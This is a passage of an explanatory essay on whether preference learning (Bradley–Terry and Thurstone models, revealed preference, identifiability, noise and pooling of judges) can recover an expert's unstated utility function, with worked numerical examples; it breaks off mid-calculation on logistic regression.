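# Can preference learning recover a utility function that experts cannot state?

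## What it means to recover a utility function from choices

An experienced reviewer of research proposals can often pick the better of two without being able to state the rule she used. Preference-based learning is a family of statistical methods for such cases. A statistician records many of the reviewer's choices and fits a rule to them, instead of asking her to state one. It is harder to determine whether the fitted rule is the reviewer's own or only one that happens to give the same answers.

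If asked, the reviewer may name novelty and feasibility as her criteria. She probably cannot say how much novelty makes up for a given shortfall in feasibility, and the criteria experts report often don't match their choices. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that a person can use but cannot put into words, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), is a cyclist who keeps her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables but could not identify those syllables when asked.

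Polanyi thought scientific judgment worked the same way, and that no rules can account for how a researcher finds a good idea to start an inquiry. But his own bicycle example shows that an observer can find a rule the performer doesn't know, so it may still be possible to write down the reviewer's rule. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of imbalance. This formula is a correct and fully explicit description of what a good cyclist does, even though, as Polanyi pointed out, learning it will not keep anyone upright.

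### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone, as when a person prefers X to Y. A utility function gives each option a number, so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher number. Such numbers exist only if the person can rank any two options and, whenever she ranks X over Y and Y over Z, also ranks X over Z. People can break the second condition for understandable reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is nicer, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is nicer, so no assignment of numbers can reproduce her preferences.

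Suppose the reviewer's preferences do hang together. She scores each proposal from 0 to 10 for novelty, n, and for feasibility, f, and her hidden utility function is

u = w·n + (1 − w)·f

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to novelty. Let w be 0.6. Proposal A, with novelty 8 and feasibility 4, then has a utility of 6.4, and proposal B, with novelty 5 and feasibility 6, has a utility of 5.4. She prefers A. She does not know that w is 0.6 and might report something quite different. What she reports are her stated criteria; an estimate of w from her choices is an inferred weight. The evidence for that estimate consists of pairwise comparisons, also called binary choices: questions that show two options and ask which is better.

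### Where the method came from

Economists turned to choices because they had trouble saying what utility was. Some argued that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that this amounts to saying that people do what they do. In 1938 he had proposed starting from the choices themselves. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the corresponding test, the weak axiom of revealed preference: a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not on another occasion reveal one for y over x. Observed choices can violate this axiom, so utility theory could now be tested.

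A shopper who reverses herself even once violates the weak axiom, and people often reverse themselves. Eleven years before Samuelson's proposal, the psychologist Louis Thurstone used such reversals as data. An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days will not always favour the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone explained this by supposing that each specimen produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Specimens of similar quality therefore swap places often and very unequal ones hardly ever, so the proportion of judgments going each way measures how far apart the two are. In the simplest version, where all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, a specimen that wins 73 comparisons out of 100 is about 0.87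 standard deviations above its rival.

This gave Thurstone a scale for things that no instrument can measure. He later described its unit as subjective in *The Measurement of Value*, but noted that the method still allows checks of internal consistency. For instance, the distance from specimen A to specimen C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version most people now use. They gave each item a positive number, its worth, and set the chance of choosing A over B equal to A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess players in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

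One of their first examples concerned pork. Two judges tasted roasts from pigs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reprinted the results:

| Diet | Judge 1: times chosen (worth) | Judge 2: times chosen (worth) | Both judges together (worth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 (0.05) | 7 of 10 (0.53) | 8 of 20 (0.25) |
| 2 | 7 of 10 (0.47) | 5 of 10 (0.30) | 12 of 20 (0.43) |
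| 3 | 7 of 10 (0.47) | 3 of 10 (0.17) | 10 of 20 (0.33) |

The judges disagree, but they seem close to indifferent when pooled. Under the fitted worths, the chance of choosing diet 2 over diet 1 is 90% for the first judge and 36% for the second, so the pooled figure of 63% describes neither of them. A single utility function fitted to a panel of experts may likewise represent preferences that none of them has.

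### The Bradley–Terry formula

If utility is the logarithm of worth, the model becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Only differences in utility affect the choice probabilities, so adding ten to every option's utility leaves them unchanged. Proposal A above has a utility 1 higher than B's. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance that the reviewer picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. She picks B the other 27% of the time. In the model, this is response noise, meaning variation in her answers that the utility function does not explain. She picks each proposal 50% of the time if their utilities are equal, and the better one 88% of the time if they differ by 2.

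Recovery means running this calculation backwards. For this pair, the difference in utility is 5w − 2. A reviewer with a w of 0.2 would pick A 27% of the time, one with a w of 0.4 would be evenly split, and one with a w of 0.6 would pick A 73% of the time. So a statistician who sees a reviewer pick A 73% of the time can solve for w and get 0.6. In practice, the statistician shows the reviewer many different pairs rather than repeating one, and finds the weights that make the full set of answers most probable. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits this form of the model, in which the logarithm of worth is a weighted sum of an item's features, to A. Springall. This form is convenient because it also gives a utility for proposals the reviewer has never seen.

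That backwards step assumes that the reviewer's noise is exactly the size the formula implies. A steadier reviewer with the same w would pick A more than 73% of the time, and a statistician who ignored her steadiness would overestimate w. Pairs that trade novelty against feasibility at different rates can separate weight from noise, but some things about u cannot be recovered however many choices she makes.

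Hamilton and colleagues list wine tasting, university rankings and the development of large language models among the formula's uses. Language model developers use it in reward models, which they fit to people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score a model's answers.

### Why ask for comparisons

If a reviewer rates each proposal out of ten, she has to invent a scale and apply it consistently. Her 7 may mean the same as another reviewer's 5, and may not match her own 7 from last week. With a comparison, she only has to decide which of two proposals is better. Bradley recommended comparisons for experiments where no natural measuring scale exists. He had come to the method through taste tests, where it has the further advantage that people tire less when considering only a few samples at a time.

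Comparisons also weaken anchoring, the pull of an earlier number or case on a later judgment. If the reviewer has just read ten poor proposals, she may rate the next one too generously. If she reads the next two side by side, her generosity raises both, and the difference between them stays about the same. Thurstone described this effect for an observer in a tolerant mood. But he also noted that an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, so comparisons can still be biased.

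Comparing proposals in pairs also takes a lot of work. Forty proposals make 780 possible pairs, and each answer carries very little information. Thurstone's method does not allow the answer "equal", so a reviewer who has no preference must still pick one. That nearly random choice is recorded in the same way as a firm conviction, and only many other answers can show which it was.

### Predictive, structural and reflective recovery

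A model can recover a utility function in one sense but not in another. Predictive recovery means the model predicts choices the expert has not yet made. Structural recovery means the model contains the criteria, the weights and the rule for combining them that produced the choices. Reflective recovery means the model ranks options as the expert would after careful thought, free of slips and biases.

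A model can easily achieve predictive recovery without structural recovery. Suppose that in one year's funding round, more novel proposals are always less feasible, so that feasibility f is exactly 10 − n, where n is novelty. The reviewer's utility, 0.6n + 0.4f, then reduces to 4 + 0.2n. A model that uses only novelty, with u = 0.2n, gives exactly the right probability for every pair in the round, even though it gives feasibility no weight and the true weight is 0.4. The next year, a proposal with novelty 7 and feasibility 8 is compared with one with novelty 8 and feasibility 2. The reviewer has an 86% chance of choosing the more feasible proposal, but the model slightly favors the other one. Testing the model on more pairs from the first round would not have revealed this error.

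Some models that predict choices contain no utility function. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) describes a common machine learning approach in which the model takes in two options and returns the winner without scoring either one separately. Given enough data, such a model may predict well, and it can also reproduce circular preferences like those of the ornament buyer, but it has no w to read off. Even among models that do have utilities, predictive accuracy does little to distinguish one from another. Thurstone's formula and Bradley and Terry's assume differently shaped noise, yet Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually produce very similar fits.

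How much this matters depends on what one takes a preference to be. Samuelson observed that physicists find it useful to describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a certain quantity, without supposing that the ball deliberates. Some economists likewise treat preferences as only summaries of a pattern of choice. Others, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that preferences are states of mind, distinct from the choices people make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both positions. The novelty-only model fails on either view, because it goes wrong as soon as the proposals change. The two views lead to different conclusions only when models predict the same choice from every possible pair of proposals. On the first view there is then nothing left to recover, while on the second one of the models may still be wrong about the reviewer's preferences.

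Hausman's side argues, with some force, that complicated choices depend on the chooser's beliefs about what will happen as well as on her values. Judgments of feasibility are largely such beliefs. If the reviewer learns that a difficult laboratory technique has become routine, her choices will change even though her values haven't. A function fitted only to the text of proposals would represent this as a change in her values.

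There may also be no fixed weight to find. The psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued that people construct their overall preferences when asked, and that how the question is asked influences the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people give reasons their weights in the process of deciding, rather than discovering weights that already exist. If they are right about the reviewer, the 0.6 depends partly on the questionnaire, and a differently worded one might yield 0.4.

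Reflective recovery has a different difficulty, which is that a person's choices don't show which of her preferences she would endorse. A common way to handle inconsistent choices, which the LessWrong wiki traces to Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, is to treat them as random deviations from a "true" utility function. Random errors average out as the record grows, but a steady bias remains. Suppose the reviewer favours proposals from famous laboratories and would be embarrassed to find this out. A model that predicts her choices well has to include the favouritism, while one that ranks proposals as she would on reflection has to leave it out. Her choices alone can't establish that her preference for famous laboratories is a bias and her preference for novelty is a value. The philosopher Richard Arneson defined ideally considered preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation,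 calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences. At the least, someone would have to show the reviewer the pattern in her choices and ask whether she stands by it.

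## What unlimited choices can and cannot determine

Even if the reviewer answered an unlimited number of comparisons, her answers would not settle some facts about her utility function. Statisticians call a utility function identifiable if it is the only one, up to harmless rescaling, that fits unlimited data. Whether hers is identifiable depends partly on which pairs she sees, but mostly on what the statistician assumes about her mistakes.

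### Order and distance

A reviewer who makes no mistakes always picks the proposal with the higher utility, so her choices give only a ranking of the proposals from worst to best. Someone whose utility function was the cube of hers would make the same choice from every pair. Three proposals with utilities of 2, 4 and 6 are evenly spaced on her scale, but on the cubed scale their utilities are 8, 64 and 216. Economists call a utility function ordinal if only its ranking is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful too.

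If the reviewer uses a weighted sum, error-free choices are still enough to find her weights. With u = 0.6n + 0.4f, a proposal with novelty 8 and feasibility 4 ties with one that has novelty 6 and feasibility 7. They also tie on the cubed scale. Two points of novelty are therefore worth three of feasibility, which makes w equal to 0.6. The statistician can close in on this tie by asking about proposals slightly to either side of it.

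Unlimited choices can even fix distances if the statistician requires utility to be a sum of separate amounts for each criterion, because the cubed utility is no longer such a sum. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) notes that these amounts are unique apart from their units and zero points. But the distances then come from that requirement, since the reviewer's choices fit the cubed utility just as well.

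Gambles are another way to measure the distances between proposals. Suppose a funder offers the reviewer either a middling proposal for certain or a lottery that funds the best proposal with probability p and the worst one otherwise. If she chooses by expected utility and is indifferent when p is 0.7, the middling proposal's utility lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The cubed scale would imply a different p, so her answer can rule it out. But her answer also reflects her attitude to risk, and a reviewer who dislikes gambling will demand a higher p. The Bradley–Terry model uses no lotteries and estimates distances from her mistakes, treating pairs she often gets wrong as close together.

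### When more answers lead to the true preference

Any real record of choices is finite, and many preferences will fit it. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) asked when the preferences that fit the record converge to the subject's true preference as the record grows. In their setup, an experimenter shows a subject more and more pairs of options and, at each stage, picks any preference that fits all the subject's answers so far.

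Alice may pick a utility function that fits all of Bob's answers but is still badly wrong. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob always prefers the larger number. Alice asks about ever smaller numbers but never about 0 itself. At each stage, she can pick a utility function that equals 1 at 0, falls to 0 just before the smallest number she has asked about, and then rises steadily, reaching 1 again at 1. This function is continuous and fits every answer, yet it makes Bob's least favourite option as good as his favourite. Further questions push the dip closer to 0 but never remove it. More surprisingly, *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, proves that whatever Bob's preference is, Alice can keep choosing continuous preferences that fit his answers perfectly yet approach indifference among all the options.

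Alice can avoid this if she knows in advance a direction in which options improve. Suppose a higher score on either criterion never makes a proposal worse, an assumption economists call monotonicity. If the reviewer picks proposal C, with novelty 7 and feasibility 5, over proposal D, with novelty 5 and feasibility 6, then the reviewer must also prefer any proposal that scores at least as high as C on both criteria to any that scores no higher than D on both. Each answer therefore covers a whole region of pairs, and as answers accumulate, these regions rule out a dip.

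The general theorem requires that the options Alice asks about come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that she eventually ask about every pair of them. The candidate preferences must be continuous, so that a strict preference survives a small enough change in either option. They must also have no thick bands of indifference, meaning that wherever x is at least as good as y, some option near x is strictly better than some option near y. The set of candidates must also be closed, meaning that no sequence of candidates converges to something outside the set. The dipping functions violate this last condition. When all the conditions hold, every sequence of fitting preferences converges to the same limit, and if Bob's choices come from a preference in the set, that preference is the limit. In many common settings, monotonicity and a weak form of transitivity together guarantee the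 last two conditions.

The funding round in which feasibility was always 10 minus novelty fails the condition on questions, because every proposal lay on a single line. But the questions need not cover every possible option if the form of the preference is known. Chambers and colleagues show that for expected-utility preferences a small region of lotteries is enough, provided the region has an interior. Similarly, if a reviewer uses a weighted sum, choices between proposals within a small patch of novelty and feasibility scores would reveal the weights, but choices along a line would not.

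Monotonicity is harder to justify for experts' preferences. It makes sense for bundles of goods or amounts of money, where more is better. *Preference Identification* gives the allocation of dissimilar objects as a case where it does not, because people may rank them differently. Research proposals, taken as texts, are also dissimilar objects, so the monotone results apply only after someone has decided which features to score and whether more of each is better or worse. The results offer a way to recover trade-offs among known criteria, but they cannot help with a criterion that the expert uses and nobody has recorded.

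Bob may also make mistakes, so there may be no preference that fits all his answers. Chambers and colleagues have Alice draw the pairs at random and choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers, which is the one with the smallest Kemeny distance from the record. If w = 0.6 contradicts 180 of the reviewer's thousand answers and w = 0.4 contradicts 260, the rule favours 0.6. Under some technical conditions, her estimate converges to Bob's true preference as long as he is more likely than not to choose the option he prefers from any pair in which he has a strict preference. His error rate can otherwise differ from pair to pair in any way, and Alice need not know it. However, her estimate only ranks the options, while the Bradley–Terry model also gives the distances between them in utility.

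### From a preference to a utility function

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) warn in *Recovering Utility* that choices may not reveal a utility function even when it is the only one of a given form that fits the preference, apart from its unit and zero point. Decision theorists often prove this kind of uniqueness and conclude that choices can reveal the function. Dividing the reviewer's utility function by any positive number k and adding 5 gives a function that ranks proposals exactly as she does. As k grows, though, every proposal's utility approaches 5, and the limit describes a reviewer who does not care which proposal wins. In their version of the example, every function in the sequence has the same overall size, so a casual normalisation does not prevent the collapse.

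Anchoring the scale at points whose order everyone knows fixes this problem. For gambles over money, Chambers and colleagues assume that more money is never worse, and give the lowest payment a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. Then, for a broad class of preferences that includes expected utility, the estimated utilities converge to the true ones whenever the estimated preferences do. For options scored on several criteria, they find the option with the same score on every criterion that the chooser considers equally good, and use that score as the utility. The reviewer is indifferent between proposal A, with novelty 8 and feasibility 4, and a proposal with 6.4 on both, so A's utility is 6.4.

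They also bound how quickly such estimates improve when answers contain errors. For smooth utility functions over d features, in a class of limited richness, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of answers. Halving it takes 16 times as many answers with two features and about a million times as many with ten. These are worst-case figures for a very broad class, and learning a weighted sum takes far fewer answers. The bound also assumes that the chance of a correct answer stays a fixed margin above one half, however close the two options are. The Bradley–Terry model violates this assumption because that chance approaches one half as the utilities become equal.

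### Separating preference from noise

In the Bradley–Terry formula as given earlier, every chooser is equally steady. A more general version adds a number b for steadiness:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(u(A) − u(B))))

A reviewer with b = 1 who sees a utility difference of 2 picks the better proposal 88% of the time, and so does a reviewer with b = 2 who sees a difference of 1. Only the product of b and the difference affects the choices, so no number of comparisons can show whether a reviewer cares twice as much about proposals or is twice as steady in judging them.

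The confound does less damage to her weights. Proposals A and B differ in utility by 5w − 2, and C and D by 3w − 1. The first two rows of this table describe reviewers who behave identically on A and B and differently on C and D:

| | w | b | Picks A over B | Picks C over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 0.6 | 1 | 73% | 69% |
| Steadier reviewer with another weight | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 73% |
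| Original reviewer, but unsure about A and B | 0.6 | 0.5 for A and B, 1 for C and D | 62% | 69% |
| What a model with one fixed b infers from the row above | 0.44 | 2.5 | 62% | 69% |

With two pairs, the statistician has two equations and can solve them for b·w and b·(1 − w). The ratio of these products gives the weights. Their sum gives b, but only because the weights add up to 1 by convention.

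This solution requires b to be the same for every pair. In the third row, the reviewer finds A and B hard to compare, perhaps because they come from different fields, so her choices are noisier. A statistician who assumes a fixed b mistakes this noise for a small difference in utility. The resulting model puts more weight on feasibility than on novelty, although she values novelty more, and it overstates how consistent her choices are. The model still reproduces both percentages exactly, so its fit does not reveal the error. More pairs might reveal it, but only if the difficulty of a comparison does not vary systematically with the differences in the criteria.

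Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses the name simple scalability for the usual assumption that the chance of each choice depends only on where the two options sit on a single utility scale. This assumption has a testable consequence: someone who usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as reliably as she makes either of those choices. A person who picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 60% of the time violates it. Her choices still give a clear order, but the gaps between her percentages no longer measure gaps in utility.

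Even the order of a person's utilities can be recovered from her choices only with an assumption about how those utilities vary. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, treat utilities as fluctuating from moment to moment, much as Thurstone did, and define a person's preference by the averages. They restate a result well known to specialists, that her preference cannot be inferred from choice frequencies if the fluctuations can have any shape. In their example, a person with a varying attitude to risk chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher average utility because she sometimes likes it very much and only ever dislikes it moderately.

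Alice's rule assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, so under it the certain payment would be this person's preference. Both answers are calculated correctly, but Alice's rule defines the preference by what the person favours most often, while the other answer defines it by the person's average utility. The two agree if the fluctuations are symmetrical.

### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to infer the shape of the noise in people's choices. If the minority choices in a pair are unusually fast, they probably come from moments of strong feeling, and the majority choice may be misleading about which option the person prefers overall.

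Their test records many choices between the same two options, x and y, and how long each choice took. For every possible time limit, it counts the choices made within that limit. If x is ahead of y at every limit, x's average utility is at least as high as y's, whatever the shape of the noise. If x is chosen 60 times out of 100 but y leads by 15 to 10 among the choices made in under three seconds, the test is inconclusive. When the noise is symmetrical, however, the test always finds the true order.

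Response times can also help when some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose the reviewer usually prefers z to both x and y, and nobody has asked her to compare x with y. If she chooses z over x slowly but z over y quickly, that suggests x is closer to z in value, and so better than y. If the noise is symmetrical, this inference is valid even when some pairs are noisier than others, provided the statistician compares the right times. If the reviewer picks z over x 75% of the time, the right time is the one by which she had made a third of those choices. The fraction is different for other percentages. If the noise also has the same shape and size in every pair, the statistician can use response times to predict the exact percentages for a pair the reviewer has not been asked to compare, without knowing what the shape is.

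All this assumes that a given utility difference takes about the same time to judge in any pair. Research proposals are long, and some are harder to read than others, so a slow answer may only mean that a proposal was dense. The first test is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares times within a single pair, where a fixed reading time delays both answers equally. But it needs many answers to the same pair, and an expert may remember her previous answer instead of choosing afresh.

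### Values and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a much more general objection. It models a person as a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly this behaviour, since the planner could ignore the reward function and output the behaviour regardless. More observation cannot help, because this is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

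The reviewer's choices therefore fit several absurd explanations. She may want nothing and choose from habit. She may want only to make the choices she makes, in which case she is perfectly rational. Or she may want the worst proposal to win and be very bad at bringing that about. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows this last explanation, because reversing the sign of every utility and setting b to −1 leaves all the percentages unchanged.

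Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible account of a person has to include much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine by less. Reversing the signs in such an account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity also cannot distinguish her values from their opposite.

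Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The first theorem has a one-line proof, and the reversal of signs is clearly valid. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The paper supports it with informal evidence, such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the results hold only for languages the paper calls reasonable. But the reversal alone shows that some assumption must come from outside the data.

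The usual reply is that modest assumptions are enough. Chambers and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose what they prefer than what they don't, which rules out a reviewer who wants the worst proposal to win. But a reviewer could also have no preference among the proposals and choose from habit. The assumption doesn't exclude her, because it applies only to pairs in which the chooser has a strict preference, so total indifference is consistent with any choices. Their separate condition against thick bands of indifference does rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object in principle, since they too hope that a few assumptions about planner and reward will make it possible to infer the rest from enough data.

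The reviewer who favours famous laboratories shows how much the assumption about errors settles. Suppose fame adds 1 to a proposal's pull on her. A proposal worth 5.8 from a famous laboratory then beats one worth 6.4 from an unknown laboratory 60% of the time. Those choices are correct if she values fame, but if fame is a bias, she is choosing wrongly 60% of the time, which the assumption does not allow. The assumption therefore gives a unique answer, but only by counting every steady tendency as a preference. That is adequate for predicting her choices and for structural recovery, which seeks the rule behind them whether or not she would endorse it. It is not adequate for reflective recovery, where the dispute is over whether a tendency like hers is a preference or a bias.

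Another form of the reply is that models of human error will be somewhat wrong, but small errors do little damage. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that this is sometimes false. For any set of observed continuous actions, they could construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since it puts the person's biases at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved a more reassuring result, which assumes that the chance of each action responds smoothly to the reward, so that making chocolate more rewarding never shifts someone who prefers chocolate towards vanilla. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour. Tests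 with simulated biases, and with people playing the video game Lunar Lander, were consistent with the reassuring result.

This is good evidence that a nearly correct model of error is useful. But Hong and colleagues set aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise by assuming that the correct model would lead to a unique reward. Their bound applies when a model is close to the truth, and behaviour alone cannot establish that it is.

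Models that assume the wrong type of irrationality do more harm. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that they damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person walked to a nearby reward because she was too short-sighted to see a larger one further off. A model that assumed ordinary random error inferred that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that does not account for this infers that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the inferred reward moves towards the opposite of the true one. A reviewer who has no time to read the methods sections could mislead a model in the same way, by appearing not to care about feasibility.

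### Pooling several experts

Few experts will answer thousands of comparisons, so researchers often combine answers from many people and fit one utility function to them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what that function represents when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model. A common example is the identity of the person answering. The paper proves that if pairs are drawn evenly and data are unlimited, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

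A pooled model's ranking of two proposals can depend on which other proposals are included, even if nobody on the panel changes their mind. Suppose 60% of a panel rank three proposals X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but beats Z every time, so its average is 70%. The pooled model therefore puts Y first, although most of the panel prefer X to Y. If Z is removed, the model puts X first.

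Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, trained on users' choices between its answers. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each user in an 80% majority and raises it by 10 units for each of the rest. Average utility then rises by 1.2, but the answer that mentions the grants loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, because the same choices are compatible with different averages. The pooled ranking does match the average if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved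 distribution for every option, but a panel that divides into schools of thought does not meet that condition.

Differences between people can also make pooled answers look as if some comparisons are hard. In a snack-food experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that used the first two figures would predict 88% for the third. The gap could be due to chocolate and fruit being hard to compare, or to perfectly consistent people ranking the snacks differently. The same figures arise if 58% rank them KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% rank them fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, fruit, M&M's. In this experiment and another on judging the similarity of images, Si found that differences between people explained the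 pattern better than difficulty did. But such differences can't explain every pattern, since figures of 90%, 90% and 60% cannot come from any mixture of people who each satisfy simple scalability.

A model can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a spread of utilities to each option instead of a single number, and measured how much of the total variation the options explained. In data from people who compared chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, the options explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the two sets were combined without labels. A low figure is a warning, but it cannot show whether the cause is several kinds of judge or one erratic judge. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the spread also leaves out the fact that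 the same person gave many of the answers. Recording which expert gave each answer avoids this loss.

Auriau and colleagues proved that a finite series of questions can, in principle, recover two people's separate utility functions even if their answers arrive in pairs that don't show who gave which. In their example, a long-distance traveller and a commuter are buying electric cars. The questioner describes a car with a range of 200 km that costs €30,000, and asks what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000. Each question like this gives two rates of exchange between price and range. The questioner then asks about neighbouring stretches of the price and range scales, and uses the answers to work out which rates belong to the same person.

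The proof requires exactly two people who answer without error and whose utility is a sum of piecewise linear functions that bend at known points. Their answers must also state an amount, which gives far more information than a choice between two options. The proof does not determine each person's unit of utility, because the procedure sets one slope to 1 for both of them. Even after recovering both functions, the questioner could not tell which person cares more about getting the better car.

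## How the learning works, tested on known utilities

The simplest way to learn the reviewer's weight is to rule out every weight that contradicts her answers. Her utility function is still u = w·n + (1 − w)·f, with a hidden w of 0.6, and the statistician starts knowing only that w lies between 0 and 1. The reviewer picks proposal E, with novelty 8 and feasibility 3, over proposal F, with novelty 4 and feasibility 6. E's utility is 3 + 5w and F's is 6 − 2w, so w must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. She then picks H, with novelty 5 and feasibility 7, over G, with novelty 7 and feasibility 2. H's utility is 7 − 2w and G's is 2 + 5w, so w must be below 5/7, or about 0.71.

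The next pair should split the remaining interval in half, at its midpoint of 4/7. A reviewer with exactly that weight would value three points of novelty as much as four of feasibility, so she would be indifferent between J, with novelty 8 and feasibility 2, and K, with novelty 5 and feasibility 6. The real reviewer's choice between them rules out half of the interval. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, ten ideal answers of this kind shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024 and locate w to within about 0.001.

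### When an answer is wrong

Real answers contain errors. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with a steadiness b of 1, the reviewer mistakenly picks F over E 23% of the time. If she does so on the first question, the statistician concludes that w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Even if she answers every later question correctly, her answers only push the estimate toward the top of the remaining interval. It converges on 0.43, which looks very precise but wrongly makes feasibility the more important criterion.

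She will almost certainly make at least one mistake in the sequence. As the interval narrows, each new pair comes closer to a tie, and she gets near-ties wrong almost half the time. If the gaps in novelty and feasibility always add up to seven points, as in the pairs above, she has about a 1 in 400 chance of answering all ten questions correctly.

A Bayesian update avoids the problem by making weights less probable instead of impossible. The statistician gives each candidate weight a starting probability. After an answer, the statistician multiplies each probability by the chance that a reviewer with that weight would have answered that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. This table follows four candidates after the reviewer mistakenly picks F:

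| Candidate w | Starting probability | Chance of picking F | Probability after she picks F | Probability after eight more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 83% | 49% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 55% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 23% | 14% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 7% | 4% | 5% |

In eight more pairs with the same trade-off as E and F, she picks the more novel proposal six times. These answers make the true weight the best supported again. Under strict elimination, the nine answers, including the first, contradict one another and rule out every possible weight.

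This protection depends on estimating realistically how noisy her answers are. A statistician who assumed that b was 5 would treat her mistake as nearly impossible and, after one answer, would lower the probability of the true weight from 25% to about 0.1%.

### Fitting all the answers at once

Logistic regression uses the same formula but finds the single set of weights that makes the whole record most probable. It works on the differences between the two options in each pair. E scores 4 points higher than F on novelty and 3 lower on feasibility, while H scores 2 points lower than G on novelty and 5 higher on feasibility. The model multiplies each difference by the weight for that criterion, adds the results and puts the total into the logistic formula.

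Suppose the record contains 100 pairs like the first, in which the reviewer picks the proposal like E 77 times, and 100 like the second, in which she picks the proposal like H 69 times. The computer starts with both coefficients at zero, which predicts 50% for every pair. Those predictions are too low by 0.27 and 0.19. Multiplying each shortfall by the differences in its pair shows which way to move:

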